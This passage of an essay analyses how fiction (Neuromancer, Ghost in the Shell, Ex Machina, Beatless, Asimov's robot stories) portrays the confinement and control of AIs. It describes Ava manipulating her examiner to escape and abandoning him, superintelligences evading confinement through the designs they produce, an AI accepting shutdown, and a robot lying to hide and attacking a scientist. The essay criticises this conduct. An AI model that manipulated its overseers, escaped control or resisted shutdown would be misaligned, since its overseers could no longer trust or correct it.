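The film prepares the audience for this scene in its opening minutes, when a foreign diplomat tries to take a programmer out of the country. Crawford (2017) goes through the dialogue in *the diplomacy of ghost in the shell*. The police say that removing "classified programmers" endangers national security, and the diplomat replies that he has immunity and that the programmer has signed a statement asking for asylum. Kusanagi then shoots the diplomat dead. The programmer's case fails even though he is human, his papers are in order and a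 foreign government supports him, and the Puppet Master has even less to support its own case.

Section 9 never rules on the request because Section 6 agents, hidden by camouflage suits, break in and carry off the body first.

### The merger with Kusanagi

Kusanagi follows them to an abandoned building, where a tank guards the body. She tears her own artificial body apart trying to open the tank's hatch. Her colleague Batou destroys the tank and, at her request, connects her to the Puppet Master so she can find out what it is.

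The Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that it still lacks two abilities every living thing has, to reproduce and to die. It could copy itself, but copies bring no variety, and a single virus could destroy them all. It wants to merge with her instead. Both of them would change, it would be able to die, and she would leave its offspring in the networks. When she asks for a guarantee that she will remain herself, it says that there isn't one and that her wish to stay as she is limits her.

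The Puppet Master is more honest with Kusanagi than Wintermute is with most of its crew, since it tells her what she would give up before they merge. But the conditions for consent are poor. Her body is in pieces, government snipers are approaching, and she asks questions but never clearly agrees. They merge as the snipers fire. The shots destroy the Puppet Master's head, and Batou saves Kusanagi's brain and puts it into the body of a child. The person who wakes up says she is neither Kusanagi nor the Puppet Master. She leaves Batou's house and looks out over the city, thinking about how vast the net is.

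SlashFilm reads the ending as the next stage of human evolution. *The Cyborg in our Shells* (Huynh, 2018), a student essay, raises the idea that people already live in an era of cyborgs. On that view, merging with the Puppet Master is a smaller change for Kusanagi than it looks, because a company built her body and she has long been connected to the same networks as the Puppet Master. The film does support the evolutionary reading, but that is how the Puppet Master itself describes the merger, and it has an obvious interest in her accepting.

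A ten-part television version, *The Ghost in the Shell*, ended on 8 September 2026. According to *Dandadan Studio's Biggest Summer Anime Director Breaks Silence on Finale* (2026), Kusanagi still hunts the Puppet Master, but the series follows the manga much more closely than the 1995 film did.

### Whom the law protects

The Turing rules in *Neuromancer* are meant to protect people from AIs, and Wintermute's behaviour suggests that people need that protection. Wintermute kills three police officers and Corto, and Case wonders whether it also arranged Linda Lee's death. In its defence, the law left it no honest way to get what it wanted, because the police would have wiped it for trying, but nothing in the book suggests that it would have preferred one. The case for the police is weaker after the merger, because they feared what a free AI would do to humanity and the merged mind shows hardly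 any interest in humanity.

Wintermute gets very little from the law in return. It is a citizen of sorts, but the novel never mentions a right it could use against its owners. The owners do better, since they keep the machine and surround it with software that can kill an intruder. But the Turing rules bind them too, because a company that made its AI smarter would lose it. Limiting the power of a family as rich as Tessier-Ashpool may be the most important thing the law does for everybody else.

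In *Ghost in the Shell*, the state owns the AI, and the law mainly protects the state's secrets. Hacking people's minds is illegal, but Section 6 wrote a program that does it and then presented the program to other departments as a criminal hacker. This program, the Puppet Master, would be a dangerous witness whether or not it is alive, so Section 6 steals it back and tries to destroy it. No one helps the garbage collector whose mind was hacked. At the end, Batou reports that the government has passed the fighting off as terrorism, the foreign minister has resigned and Nakamura is under investigation. These officials face more consequences than anyone in *Colossus*, but the public still doesn't learn what happened.

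Wintermute never argues that it deserves to be free. It finds out what each person wants or fears, much as the prisoner in *Ex Machina* does with her single examiner, and a police force can reasonably treat that as a crime to prevent. The Puppet Master has committed crimes too, but it also makes a claim that somebody would have to judge, and neither security department is a court. Tighter security would have helped against Wintermute, but it would not have settled whether the Puppet Master was telling the truth.

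Merging puts both AIs beyond the reach of the law. The Turing police can wipe a machine in Berne, but they can't wipe the entire matrix. Section 6 has a file on Project 2501, and Section 9 employed Major Kusanagi, but neither still exists in that form. Both stories leave open what rights or duties the new being has and who could stop it if it turned out to be dangerous.

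## Ex Machina: the prisoner and her examiner

In *Ex Machina*, one man confines and watches the machine, with no law or police force involved. Alex Garland wrote and directed the film, his first as a director. It premiered in London in December 2014 and reached American cinemas the following April. Nathan, the founder of a search engine company called Blue Book, has built a robot named Ava and keeps her locked up in his house. Caleb, a 26-year-old programmer at the company, wins a staff contest to spend a week with Nathan and discovers that he is there to examine her. By the end of the week, Nathan is dead, Caleb is locked in and Ava is free.

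### The house and its locks

Caleb is confined too, though more comfortably than Ava. A helicopter drops him in the wilderness and will not return until the week is over. He has to sign a non-disclosure agreement before he hears what Nathan is working on. His bedroom has no windows, and his key card opens only some of the doors. Nathan presents the card as a convenience, since Caleb will never have to wonder where he may go.

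Ava has never left her apartment. Cameras film her, and Caleb talks to her through a glass wall. During the frequent power cuts, the cameras go dead and the security system locks every door. This is sensible for a prison, because an electrical fault can't release anyone. Ava has found out how to cause the power cuts, which give her a few minutes of privacy but don't help her escape.

### A Turing test with the answer given away

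Nathan first tells Caleb that he will be the human part of a Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer. He started from a party game in which an interrogator reads written answers from a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then imagined a machine taking one of the parts. In the modern version, a judge who can't see the participants reads a conversation between a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

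Caleb objects that he can see Ava is a robot. She has a human face and hands, but her torso and limbs are partly transparent. Nathan replies that the real test is to show Caleb the robot and "see if you still feel she has consciousness", a line that Shanahan (2015) used as an epigraph in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an interview with Scientific American, Garland says that somebody checking the script pointed out that a Turing test needs blind controls, so he wrote the exchange to explain that Nathan's test is not a Turing test.

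Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who advised on the film, calls Caleb's test of Ava the Garland test in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). The name has caught on a little. *React to This (RTT)* (2025), a robotics paper about nonverbal Turing tests, lists it among the earlier proposals. Shanahan likes the test because it matches the way people treat one another. People don't collect evidence that a friend is conscious before treating him as a fellow creature. Caleb likewise starts to treat Ava as a person after spending time with her, without reasoning his way to a verdict.

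The result depends on the examiner as much as on the machine, so two people could talk to Ava and reach opposite verdicts. Real systems already get mixed results. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, write that language models can give users a strong sense of connection with something human-like even when the users know it is artificial. They also cite polling in which about 10 percent of adults believed AI was already conscious. Those people know that a chatbot is a machine, so it has passed the Garland test with them, even though it has no face as Ava does.

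### The sessions

In the first session, Ava and Caleb mostly make conversation. She tells him she has never met anyone new. Afterwards Caleb wants to discuss how her language works, but Nathan wants to know how Caleb feels about her.

In the second session, Ava complains that their talks are one-sided and starts questioning Caleb. He tells her that his parents died in a car crash when he was fifteen and that he learned to program while recovering. When the power fails, she warns him that Nathan is not his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. Once the cameras are back on, she resumes the earlier conversation as if nothing had happened. Caleb doesn't tell Nathan about the warning, so he and Ava now share a secret.

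Ava tells Caleb that if she could go out, she would visit a busy city intersection to watch the people. She puts on a dress and a wig to show him how she would look, then asks whether he is attracted to her, because his facial expressions suggest it. In the fourth session, Caleb suspects that Nathan stages the power cuts to see how he and Ava behave when they think nobody is watching, but Ava reveals that she causes them herself for the same reason.

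By the fifth session Ava is openly testing Caleb, asking him questions and telling him when he is lying. She then asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, and why anybody should be able to switch her off when nobody can do that to him, but he has no answer.

Nathan answers the first part later, when he tells Caleb he plans to build a new model and wipe Ava's memory. Caleb gets him drunk, takes his key card and finds recordings of earlier robots, all in the form of women, whom Nathan also held captive. Kyoko, Nathan's silent housekeeper, peels back her skin to show Caleb that she is a robot as well. Caleb is so shaken that he cuts open his arm to make sure he isn't one.

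By now Caleb believes that Ava is conscious, that she cares for him and that Nathan is about to destroy her. He has good evidence of Nathan's plan, because Nathan announced it himself. He infers that Ava is conscious from her behaviour, and has only her word that she cares for him. When he next meets her, he promises to get her out.

### What Nathan was testing

Nathan has been listening through a battery-powered camera he put in Ava's room, which kept recording during the power cuts. On the last day he tells Caleb that the contest was a sham and that he picked Caleb for his emotional profile, as a lonely and decent young man who would want to help. Nathan was testing whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, not what Caleb thought of her. Because she won Caleb over, Nathan declares the test a success.

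Nathan thinks he has also prevented the escape, because Caleb had said he would change the locks that night. But Caleb, suspecting that Nathan was listening, had already changed them the night before, while Nathan lay drunk, so the doors now open when the power fails. Ava could always cut the power, and Caleb had access to the security system for an evening, but neither could have opened her door alone.

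Ava walks out and meets Kyoko. Nathan knocks Caleb unconscious and breaks off Ava's forearm in a struggle. Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back, and Ava takes the knife and kills him. Kyoko doesn't survive the fight. Ava asks Caleb to wait, repairs herself with parts and skin from the earlier robots, and leaves him locked in, ignoring his shouts. The helicopter that was coming for Caleb takes her away, and the last scene shows her in a crowd at an intersection.

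Nathan's conclusion goes further than his evidence. Ava has shown that she can predict what Caleb will believe and do, which takes considerable intelligence, but a machine might do that without feeling anything. His test is even worse as an experiment in confinement. He predicted that Ava would try to win Caleb over, yet he gave Caleb a week with her and fell asleep drunk while carrying the master key.

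### A warning about manipulation

In *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, Baker (2024) treats the film as a cautionary tale about a thinking machine that manipulates and deceives. The plot supports this reading well, since almost everything Ava says to Caleb helps her escape, and she abandons him once the door is open. Her looks help persuade him, an idea that *Beatless* develops, although the companion in *Her* persuades with only a voice. Early writers on AI safety debated whether a confined AI could talk a human guard into letting it out, and they disagreed about how much to rely on a guard's resolve.

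The film is more convincing as a warning about guards than about machines. Nathan gave Ava only one way out, through Caleb's feelings, and let her know what would happen if she stayed, so her behaviour doesn't show how she would have treated people who had not imprisoned her. But leaving Caleb to a probable death still counts against her, because he was no longer in her way and unlocking one more door would have taken very little effort.

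### An escape from captivity

When Scientific American suggested that the film's message was that people won't be able to control AIs, Garland answered that "if you create them you shouldn't be trying to control them", because sentient machines would have rights. He was uneasy about a January 2015 open letter in which AI scientists pledged to make AIs do what people want. He said this was fine as long as the AIs are not self-aware. He doesn't find Caleb's attraction foolish. In PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018), he says that people value each other for their minds, so somebody could reasonably be attracted to a machine that had one.

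The recordings are the best support for this reading. In one, an earlier robot named Jade demands her freedom and beats on the glass until her arms break apart. Colin Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, describes Ava as the victim of psychological torture by her creator. If Ava is conscious, she has as good a reason to kill Nathan as any prisoner whose jailer is about to destroy her. Her treatment of Caleb is harder to defend, though one can see why she might not trust him. He is the only living person who knows what she is, he watched her on the cameras in her room, and she cannot know what he would expect in return for his help.

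As Ava leaves, she looks back over the house and smiles, with nobody there to see it. Shanahan told Y Combinator that he had advised Garland to cut the smile as too human. He thinks Garland kept it because a machine with no inner life would have no reason to smile in private. The script also included a shot from Ava's point of view as she talks to the helicopter pilot, showing facial recognition data and sound waves instead of the pilot's face and voice. The film-makers tried it in an early cut and dropped it. The shot would have made her seem much stranger, but not necessarily less conscious. Shanahan likes that the finished film leaves open whether she is a wronged person or a machine that has gone badly wrong.

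### Male makers and female machines

Caleb asks Nathan why he gave Ava a sexuality when she could have been a grey box. Nathan answers that no human or animal consciousness exists without one, and that one grey box would have no reason to talk to another. His answer might explain why Ava has a sex, but not why every robot in the house is a young woman. Caleb later asks whether Nathan based Ava's face on his pornography searches, and Nathan doesn't deny it.

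On this reading, the film is about men who build women to order. Nathan keeps the old models in cupboards in his bedroom and uses Kyoko for cooking and sex. Caleb is much kinder, but he also watches Ava on a screen at night without asking her, and imagines himself as her rescuer. Hyphen (2015) complained that few reviews mentioned Kyoko, and quoted the media theorist Nathan Jurgenson's description of her as "an ornament, housekeeper, cook, and sexual servant". The oversight is odd, because Kyoko strikes the first blow against Nathan.

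Viewers disagree about whether the film criticises this treatment of women or repeats it. Both men suffer for it, and the plot depends on their failure to see what the machines want for themselves. But the camera lingers on the naked bodies Nathan collected, and Kyoko never gets to explain herself.

### The whiteness of AI

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that the English-speaking West imagines intelligent machines as White. They find this pattern in humanoid robots, chatbots, stock photographs and films, and include a picture of Ava as an example. They cite a set of experiments in which between 53 and 70 percent of participants assigned a robot the race that its colouring suggested. In another study, online commenters made more than twice as many dehumanising remarks about a Black and an East Asian android as about a White one.

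Cave and Dihal think that White designers and directors copying themselves without noticing cannot fully explain why AI is portrayed as White, because the same industries have often given aliens non-White features, as with Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*. They suggest that a culture that has long credited White people with intelligence, professional skill and power will also imagine machines with those qualities as White. They add that White robot servants allow White people to imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who do much of the domestic work today. They fear that such images could reinforce prejudice about who belongs in technology, rank machines above people who are already marginalised, and direct public worry towards the jobs of White professionals. They present these ideas as interpretations that need further investigation.

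Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects Cave and Dihal's argument outright, saying that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This fairly describes the software, but their argument is about the faces people give it.

A better objection is that the single picture of Ava leaves out the rest of the film's cast. Oscar Isaac, who plays the genius, is Hispanic, and the man who ends up looking foolish is White. A Japanese-born actress plays Kyoko, a Mongolian actress plays Jade and a Black actress plays another early model, Jasmine. Ava completes her human appearance with skin from one of the Asian robots.

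However, the roles are less varied than the cast. Ava is witty and persuasive, Kyoko never speaks, and Jasmine appears without a head. Caleb takes most of the week to discover that Kyoko is a machine, apparently because he finds it believable that a real Asian woman would live like that. This fits what Cave and Dihal say about intelligence and power, but it fits their point about leisure less well, since the servant in Nathan's house isn't White.

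In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) calls for gender to be considered together with race, and *Ex Machina* is a good case for doing so. Ava's whiteness may be linked to her cleverness, but Nathan also designed her to appeal to one particular man. Park also argues that a more diverse cast would not be enough to undo the pattern, and the roles in this film support that view.

### Shanahan's part and the lone genius

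Shanahan had less to do with the film than his credit as scientific adviser suggests. Garland had been arguing with a friend who believed that machines could never be conscious, and Shanahan's book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) helped him work out the other side. The script was about 95 percent finished when Shanahan first saw it, and he corrected a few phrases. He also wrote the code that appears on screen while Caleb reprograms the locks. When run, it outputs the book's ISBN, and viewers discovered this within about a day of the film appearing on file-sharing sites.

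He admires the film's treatment of consciousness but doesn't take it as a forecast. He told Y Combinator that real AI doesn't need to have a body or resemble a person. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who reviewed the film for *New Scientist*, was also enthusiastic. Seth thought its main question was whether Ava can make a conscious person feel that she is conscious.

People often object that no single person could build Ava. Real AI systems come from large teams with enormous computing power and data, while Nathan seems to work alone and drinks heavily. The film partly accounts for this, since he owns a giant search company and trained Ava on people's searches and recordings from their phones. Garland told Scientific American that one potential backer doubted phones could be used this way, but accepted a walking, talking robot. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance then came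 out during production.

Nathan's data and money may be plausible, but his solitude serves the plot. A real laboratory would have colleagues who might object to the old androids kept in cupboards, notice his drinking or ask why one man controls access to every room. Nathan has made sure that nobody else knows Ava exists, so once he is dead and Caleb is locked in, no one is looking for her.

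## Beatless: sealed superintelligences and a machine with an owner

In Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, intelligent machines are publicly known and regulated, unlike Ava, whom Nathan keeps secret. The most powerful are kept in sealed installations. Ordinary ones work in shops and homes, and each has an owner who is responsible for what it does. The story follows Lacia, a machine that fits neither group, and Arato Endo, the seventeen-year-old schoolboy who becomes her owner.

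Hase serialized the novel in the Japanese anime magazine *Newtype*, with illustrations by redjuice. It came out as a book in October 2012. Seiji Mizushima directed the 24-episode anime adaptation, which ran between January and September 2018. The novel and the anime are both set in Japan in 2105.

### Sealed machines and what comes out of them

Computers overtook human intelligence about fifty years before the story begins. A few dozen superintelligences now exist, and the companies and governments that run them keep them cut off from outside networks.

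The owners of a sealed superintelligence want to use what it works out, so they let its designs out of the building even if they never let out the machine. The novel calls the most advanced of these products Red Boxes, which people can use but can't explain. Tokyo Otaku Mode, which put the first English translation online, describes them in its synopsis as beings that humanity does not yet fully comprehend, made from materials far beyond human technology.

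This is a serious gap in the confinement. Cutting the network stops a superintelligence from acting on the world directly, but a product it designs can act for it, and inspectors can't check a design for hidden purposes if they don't understand it. The owners could close the gap by refusing every design that people can't understand, but they would lose much of the machine's value.

The ordinary robots are called hIEs (Humanoid Interface Elements). According to Tokyo Otaku Mode, they fill jobs left empty by a collapse in the birth rate. The order is reversed in *R.U.R.*, where people stop having children after robots take over the work. The robots in *Beatless* are harder to give up because there is no idle workforce to take the jobs back.

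Robots called hIEs don't decide their own behaviour; a company called Memeframe manages it through the cloud, so a shop assistant and a home help draw on the same service. Memeframe also owns Higgins, a superintelligence that maintains the standards behind that service. Higgins can't send anyone a message, but its work affects how hIEs move and speak all over the country.

### The analog hack

People respond to a human shape even when they know it belongs to a machine. A smile puts them at ease, and tears make them want to help. Hase calls the use of this response to steer people an "analog hack". It exploits a weakness in the person looking at the machine rather than in software.

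Lacia's first job is an example. Soon after she moves in with Arato and his younger sister Yuka, she gets work as a fashion model through an online audition. People look at her because she looks like a beautiful girl. They imagine that she has tastes, moods and a life they would like to share, and they buy the clothes she models. The advertisement works without deceiving anyone, since they all know that she is an hIE and can't like a dress.

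Human models sell clothes in the same way, so the hack isn't entirely new. But a machine can watch how each person responds and adjust its behaviour, much as Ava reads Caleb's face in *Ex Machina*, and it can do this with a whole crowd. The hack can also be harmless, as when a nursing robot calms a frightened patient with a kind expression. In *Beatless, Vol. 2*, a review of the English edition, Gaffney (2020) calls the way Lacia attacks her enemies the best idea in the book and notes that her modelling work prepares the reader for it.

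Gaffney also thinks humanity chose its future with these machines when it decided to make them look like people. This seems right about the ordinary hIEs, because a society that gives its cleaning equipment a face should expect people to grow fond of it. The choice matters more with a superintelligence, which could use people's fondness for purposes they know nothing about.

*Thoughts on Beatless by Satoshi Hase*, a reader's essay on Giant Bomb's games forum, reports that the book began with *Newtype* wanting five attractive female characters to sell as figurines and hiring Hase to write a story about them. The essay cites Hase's afterword to the paperback, where he says he had a free hand as long as he used the five designs. He turned them into five machines whose looks are part of their equipment. The essay still finds plenty of male gaze in the book, since the reader sees Lacia mostly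 through the eyes of an infatuated teenage boy.

Hase later put data and artwork about his setting online for anyone to use for free, so other writers can tell stories about hIEs and analog hacks without asking him. This is unusual for a setting that a large publisher was still selling. By December 2014, according to Tokyo Otaku Mode, 18 illustrators had drawn their ideal hIE for a collection named *ANALOGHACK*. A spin-off manga, *Ptolemy's Singularity*, is set in a city on Tokyo Bay.

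### A contract in the street

Arato is kind to hIEs and thinks of them as people, but his best friends, Ryo and Kengo, don't. Arato would like to own one but can't afford it.

One night, on his way home from buying groceries, Arato runs into a shower of flower petals that take control of the machines they touch. An hIE attacks him. Lacia appears, carrying a black device the size and shape of a coffin, and protects him. When a hijacked car comes at them, she offers him a contract. She will save his life if he becomes her owner and takes full responsibility for what she does. She warns him that she has no soul, and he agrees to the contract.

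The warning is honest, and Lacia never takes it back. The title refers to the same fact, since she has no heartbeat. But the conditions for signing are terrible. Arato has seconds to decide, he doesn't know what she is or where she came from, and he will probably die if he refuses. Given how he feels about hIEs, he might well have accepted after a week's thought, but she doesn't give him that time.

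Lacia needs an owner because the law doesn't allow a machine to be responsible for its own actions. She can act with Arato's consent, and he is responsible for the consequences. In the chapter "Automatic World", they enter a high-rise to get his friend Kengo away from an attack by the Antibody Network, a violent group that opposes hIEs. Lacia hides them both with her device, which can make things invisible. Arato has a say in the goal of saving Kengo but very little in the method, which he couldn't have designed and couldn't correct if it went wrong.

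### Five machines and their owners

Lacia is one of five experimental hIEs that escaped from a Memeframe research laboratory. Higgins designed all of them, and they soon begin to fight one another.

| Machine | Equipment | Who it answers to or works with |
|---|---|---|
| Kouka | Weapons for direct combat | The Antibody Network, through Kengo |
| Snowdrop | Petals that take over other machines | Nobody |
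| Saturnus, later renamed Mariage | A machine that manufactures other objects | Erica Burrows |
| Methode | Fire | Ginga Watarai, who dies, and later Ryo |
| Lacia | The coffin-shaped device | Arato |

The five make a fair test of the ownership rule. Snowdrop has no owner and is the most frightening of them. Gaffney compares her to the killer in a slasher film because she keeps coming back after being destroyed. This suggests that having an owner is better than having none. But Methode has owners and is still ruthless, so ownership alone doesn't prevent ruthlessness.

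Erica controls her machine, Mariage, more tightly than any other owner does. Mariage defends her and otherwise stays out of the fighting. Gaffney finds Mariage dull to read about for this reason, while the Giant Bomb essay counts her as the winner because staying out lets her survive. Erica's caution shows that an owner can restrain one of these machines, but only by giving up most of what it could do for her. Arato wants Lacia's help, and he relies on her judgement every time he accepts it.

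Ryo is the heir to the family behind Memeframe and follows the escape closely. He turns from Arato's best friend into his opponent so gradually that, as Gaffney says, the reader barely notices. His suspicion of Lacia is reasonable, since she turns out to be a superintelligence that isn't confined to a sealed building. All the measures meant to keep superintelligences off the world's networks have failed in her case, and the only human check on her is Arato, who likes her.

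Several people tell Arato how dangerous Lacia is, and for a while he loses his nerve and stops trusting her, but he returns to her despite the warnings. Gaffney hated the break because he wanted the couple to stay together. His reaction shows the analog hack having some success with him too, since the people warning Arato have the better evidence at that point.

### What Higgins wants

Higgins is responsible for how hIEs behave, but people have never settled what they want hIEs to be. They use them as equipment, give them faces, and argue about whether to treat them as people. Gaffney reads the plot as the result of Higgins's frustration with this, and says Higgins engineered the events in order to make progress. On this reading, each of the five escaped machines is a different proposal for how people and machines could live together. Lacia's is that people should entrust decisions to a machine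 they have reason to believe in.

Higgins therefore gets round its confinement without leaving its silo. The machines it has designed leave a laboratory and enter other people's lives. Wintermute in *Neuromancer* had to hire a crew of criminals to do this sort of work, but Higgins can have its owners manufacture its agents, because designing hIEs is its job.

Arato and Lacia go down into the silo to shut Higgins down. Methode and Snowdrop are still dangerous, and there are now twelve copies of Kouka. The fighting only gets Arato to Higgins. He treats Higgins as he has treated Lacia, as something he can trust and ask to trust him in return, and Higgins accepts the shutdown. Lacia stops working too, but in an epilogue she returns to Arato in a new body. The anime tells the last part slightly differently.

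Such stories rarely end this way. Bowman has to dismantle HAL while it pleads with him, and Forbin never manages to turn Colossus off. AI researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off, and Higgins becomes corrigible at the last moment because a boy asks it to. The novel offers no method for building such a machine. It also gives some reason to doubt this one, since Higgins has already released five weapons into the world to get what it wanted. Anyone planning for a real Higgins would want both its agreement to be shut down and a switch that works without that agreement.

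### Believing in the smile

The description on the *Beatless (Novel)* page of Baka-Updates Manga, a reader-run database, opens with a line that sums up Arato's position well: "I believe in that smile. Even if you don't have a soul." He stops needing Lacia to have feelings and doesn't claim to understand how she works, but he trusts her anyway, and the novel presents that trust as justified.

This position has some merit. Feelings are a poor guide to conduct, since people harm those they love, and a surgeon can operate well on a patient she dislikes. People also usually rely on things they don't understand, and few passengers could explain how an aircraft stays up. Lacia has also told Arato that she has no feelings, although he would like to believe she does. Ava lets Caleb believe that she cares for him, and his whole plan depends on that belief. Arato's trust in Lacia doesn't depend on such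 a belief, so he can't be disappointed in the same way.

Distrusting the machines also has drawbacks, because Arato's society already depends on hIEs and others will use the escaped machines if he doesn't. Gaffney describes the book's question as whether humanity should move forward standing on the backs of its machines or holding their hands, and neither option lets people refuse to deal with them.

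The comparison with aircraft fails because a passenger who doesn't understand the engine can rely on engineers who do, and on the many flights the same type of aircraft has made. Nobody understands a Red Box, and there is only one Lacia. Her good record with Arato is short, and it would look the same if she were behaving well only until she no longer needed him. That matters because she can plan and is cleverer than everyone who might check her.

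The smile is also very poor evidence for Arato to rely on, because Lacia can produce it whenever it is useful, and the analog hack consists of doing that. If he trusted her because of what she had done, he could at least ask himself whether he would trust a grey box with the same record. He also trusts Higgins, which has no claim on his affection, and this suggests that he would. But by then he has spent months with Lacia, and she has shaped his idea of what machines are like.

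One could answer that Arato knows what the smile is and commits himself anyway, as people sometimes do with a friend who has let them down, so he isn't drawing a conclusion from evidence. This is generous, and it may bring out the best in the other party. It is harder to defend when the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it, and according to the publisher's description on Bookmate, an e-book service, Arato's choices will have profound implications for all of humanity.

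Gaffney raises a different problem in his review of the first volume. Characters keep comparing hIEs to cars or toasters, but in brief passages from the machines' point of view, they want things beyond serving their owners. If so, the novel hasn't fully tested trust in a machine without an inner life, because the reader has seen signs of one. Wanting something needn't involve feeling anything, since a chess program can pursue a win without caring about it. Still, a reader who has shared Lacia's or Kouka's point of view will find it easier to side with Arato than his friends do.

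Readers who aren't won over by the romance have found the book rather cold. Gaffney enjoyed it "in a strangely emotionless way" and thought its arguments about hIEs went on too long. *Beatless* lost the Seiun Award, a major Japanese science fiction prize, to *The Empire of Corpses*, which another author had completed after Project Itoh's death. The Giant Bomb essay, which reports this, recommends *Beatless* but predicts that left-wing readers will hate its liberalism, without explaining why. One likely objection is that the book spends much more time on whether one boy can trust his property than on whether she should be property.

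The same essay reports that Hase thought the book was at best five years ahead of its time. The essayist considers even that too hopeful, because within about a year Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* had a machine tell its own story, with no lovestruck boy to win the reader's sympathy for it. Martha Wells does the same in *The Murderbot Diaries*. In *Beatless*, Arato has to guess what Lacia intends. If she told the story, readers would know whether his trust was justified, which would remove the novel's central question.

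### An owner who cannot check

The rule that every machine has a responsible owner sounds sensible, and real law has similar rules. In many countries, dog owners have to pay if their dog bites someone, and employers have to pay for damage that employees do in the course of their work. Such rules let victims get compensation without having to prove, for example, what the dog intended, and they give the owner a reason to keep the dog on a lead.

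Arato serves neither purpose well, though he would still take the blame for what Lacia did. He couldn't afford an ordinary hIE, so he couldn't pay for a wrecked building. He can't supervise Lacia either, because he doesn't understand her device and she knows far more than he does about what is happening. He could order her to do nothing, as Erica more or less does with Mariage, but he would have to know in advance when her help would be dangerous.

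The rule was written for household hIEs, and it works for them. Their behaviour comes from a shared service, millions of people use them, and a buyer has a fair idea of what one will do. Lacia is therefore using a rule for appliances to give a superintelligence a legal place in society. She needs somebody to agree to this, and Arato, who thinks that everyone is basically kind, is easier to persuade than a regulator.

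The contract also greatly benefits Memeframe. The company built five machines that it didn't understand and failed to keep them in the laboratory. It had engineers, money and its own superintelligence, Higgins, to consult, so it was far better able than any customer to prevent the harm. When Arato stands in the street and accepts full responsibility for Lacia, he takes on the consequences of decisions that Memeframe made before he met her.

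## Asimov's robots, Time of Eve and Murderbot: obedience built into the mind

*Beatless* controls a robot by making a person answerable for it, whereas Isaac Asimov put the control inside the robot. The manufacturer of his robots builds three rules into every positronic brain, a fictional technology. Yasuhiro Yoshiura's anime *Time of Eve* borrows these rules and looks at what robots might be thinking while they obey them. In Martha Wells's *The Murderbot Diaries*, the control is a device that punishes disobedience, and the narrator has disabled it.

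### The Three Laws

Under the First Law, a robot may not hurt a person or stand by while a person comes to harm. Under the Second, it does what people tell it, unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it protects itself, unless that would break either of the others. A robot will therefore destroy itself on command, but it will disobey a command in order to save somebody.

Asimov first spelled out the laws in *Runaround* (1942), a story about two engineers on Mercury who send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually. The area is dangerous for Speedy, and his makers have given him an unusually strong Third Law because he was expensive. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance.

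The ranking is therefore not absolute, because a strong case of a lower law can offset a weak case of a higher one. One of the engineers ends the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which makes the First Law override the other laws.

### "Little Lost Robot"

In Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", scientists on an asteroid base sometimes work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless for about half an hour. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to drag them out. When the staff object, the robots reply that a man who means to stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. Ordering them to keep away doesn't help, because the First Law outranks the Second. When the radiation is stronger, it destroys the robots' brains before they reach anyone.

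The government gets the manufacturer to build a few robots with only the first half of the First Law, which forbids them to hurt people but doesn't require them to keep people from being hurt. The company gives in because the government offers a fortune and threatens it with hostile legislation. It hides the change from the public and even from Susan Calvin, its chief robot psychologist. To keep the secret, it leaves the serial numbers off every robot of that model.

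Then an overworked physicist, Gerald Black, loses his temper with one of the modified robots, Nestor 10. He calls it names and tells it to go and lose itself. The robot hides among sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model on a cargo ship. Calvin interviews all sixty-three, and every one denies being Nestor 10. The laws don't forbid lying, and nobody can cancel Black's order, because he gave it as forcefully as possible and had the most authority over the robot.

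Calvin explains to her colleague Peter Bogert how a modified robot could harm a man with half of the law missing. It could drop a heavy weight above him without breaking the law, because it would know it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, since gravity would then cause the harm. Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three robots, but Bogert refuses because they cost 30,000 dollars each, so they try to find Nestor 10 by experiment.

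| Test | What should give Nestor 10 away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A weight falls towards a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment | A slow start the first time, since nothing compels it to save him | All 63 robots rush forward, ten times in a row |
| The same, but the robots believe that cables in front of them will electrocute them | It stays put while the others run to their deaths | No robot moves |
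| The same, with Calvin in the chair and supposedly deadly gamma rays in between, which are really harmless infrared | It alone can tell that the rays are harmless | Nestor 10 gets up |

The second test should worry the company most. Sixty-two robots with a complete First Law stay seated while a man seems about to die. The night before, one robot had argued that a robot electrocuted on the way to the man would save nobody and could not save anyone else later. Calvin is sure that robot was Nestor 10. This reasonable argument is enough to stop the robots from following their strongest rule, without anyone altering their brains.

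Nestor 10 fails the third test through vanity. The scientists at the base have taught it physics, so it recognises infrared, and it forgets for a moment that the other robots don't. It comes towards Calvin, muttering that nobody must find it, and forces her to the ground with one arm. Black fills the room with gamma rays for five seconds, which destroys the robot and leaves her unharmed. Calvin says afterwards that the robot was only trying to attack her, because what remained of the First Law was still holding it back.

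The reference publisher EBSCO describes the story as being about robots that can't cope with a metaphor, which explains why Nestor 10 hides but not why it attacks. Calvin thinks that every intelligent being resents taking orders from an inferior, and that only the First Law makes robots put up with it. If she is right, the laws suppress a hostility that the engineers never removed. The story only partly supports her theory, since Bogert finds the other modified robots friendlier than normal, and they had worked for months without an incident. The general in charge still agrees to destroy them.

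### "The Evitable Conflict"

The First Law is intact in this 1950 story. In 2052, four positronic computers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy. War and unemployment have disappeared. Engineers used each brain to design a more complicated one, about ten times in succession, so no human can check how the Machines work.

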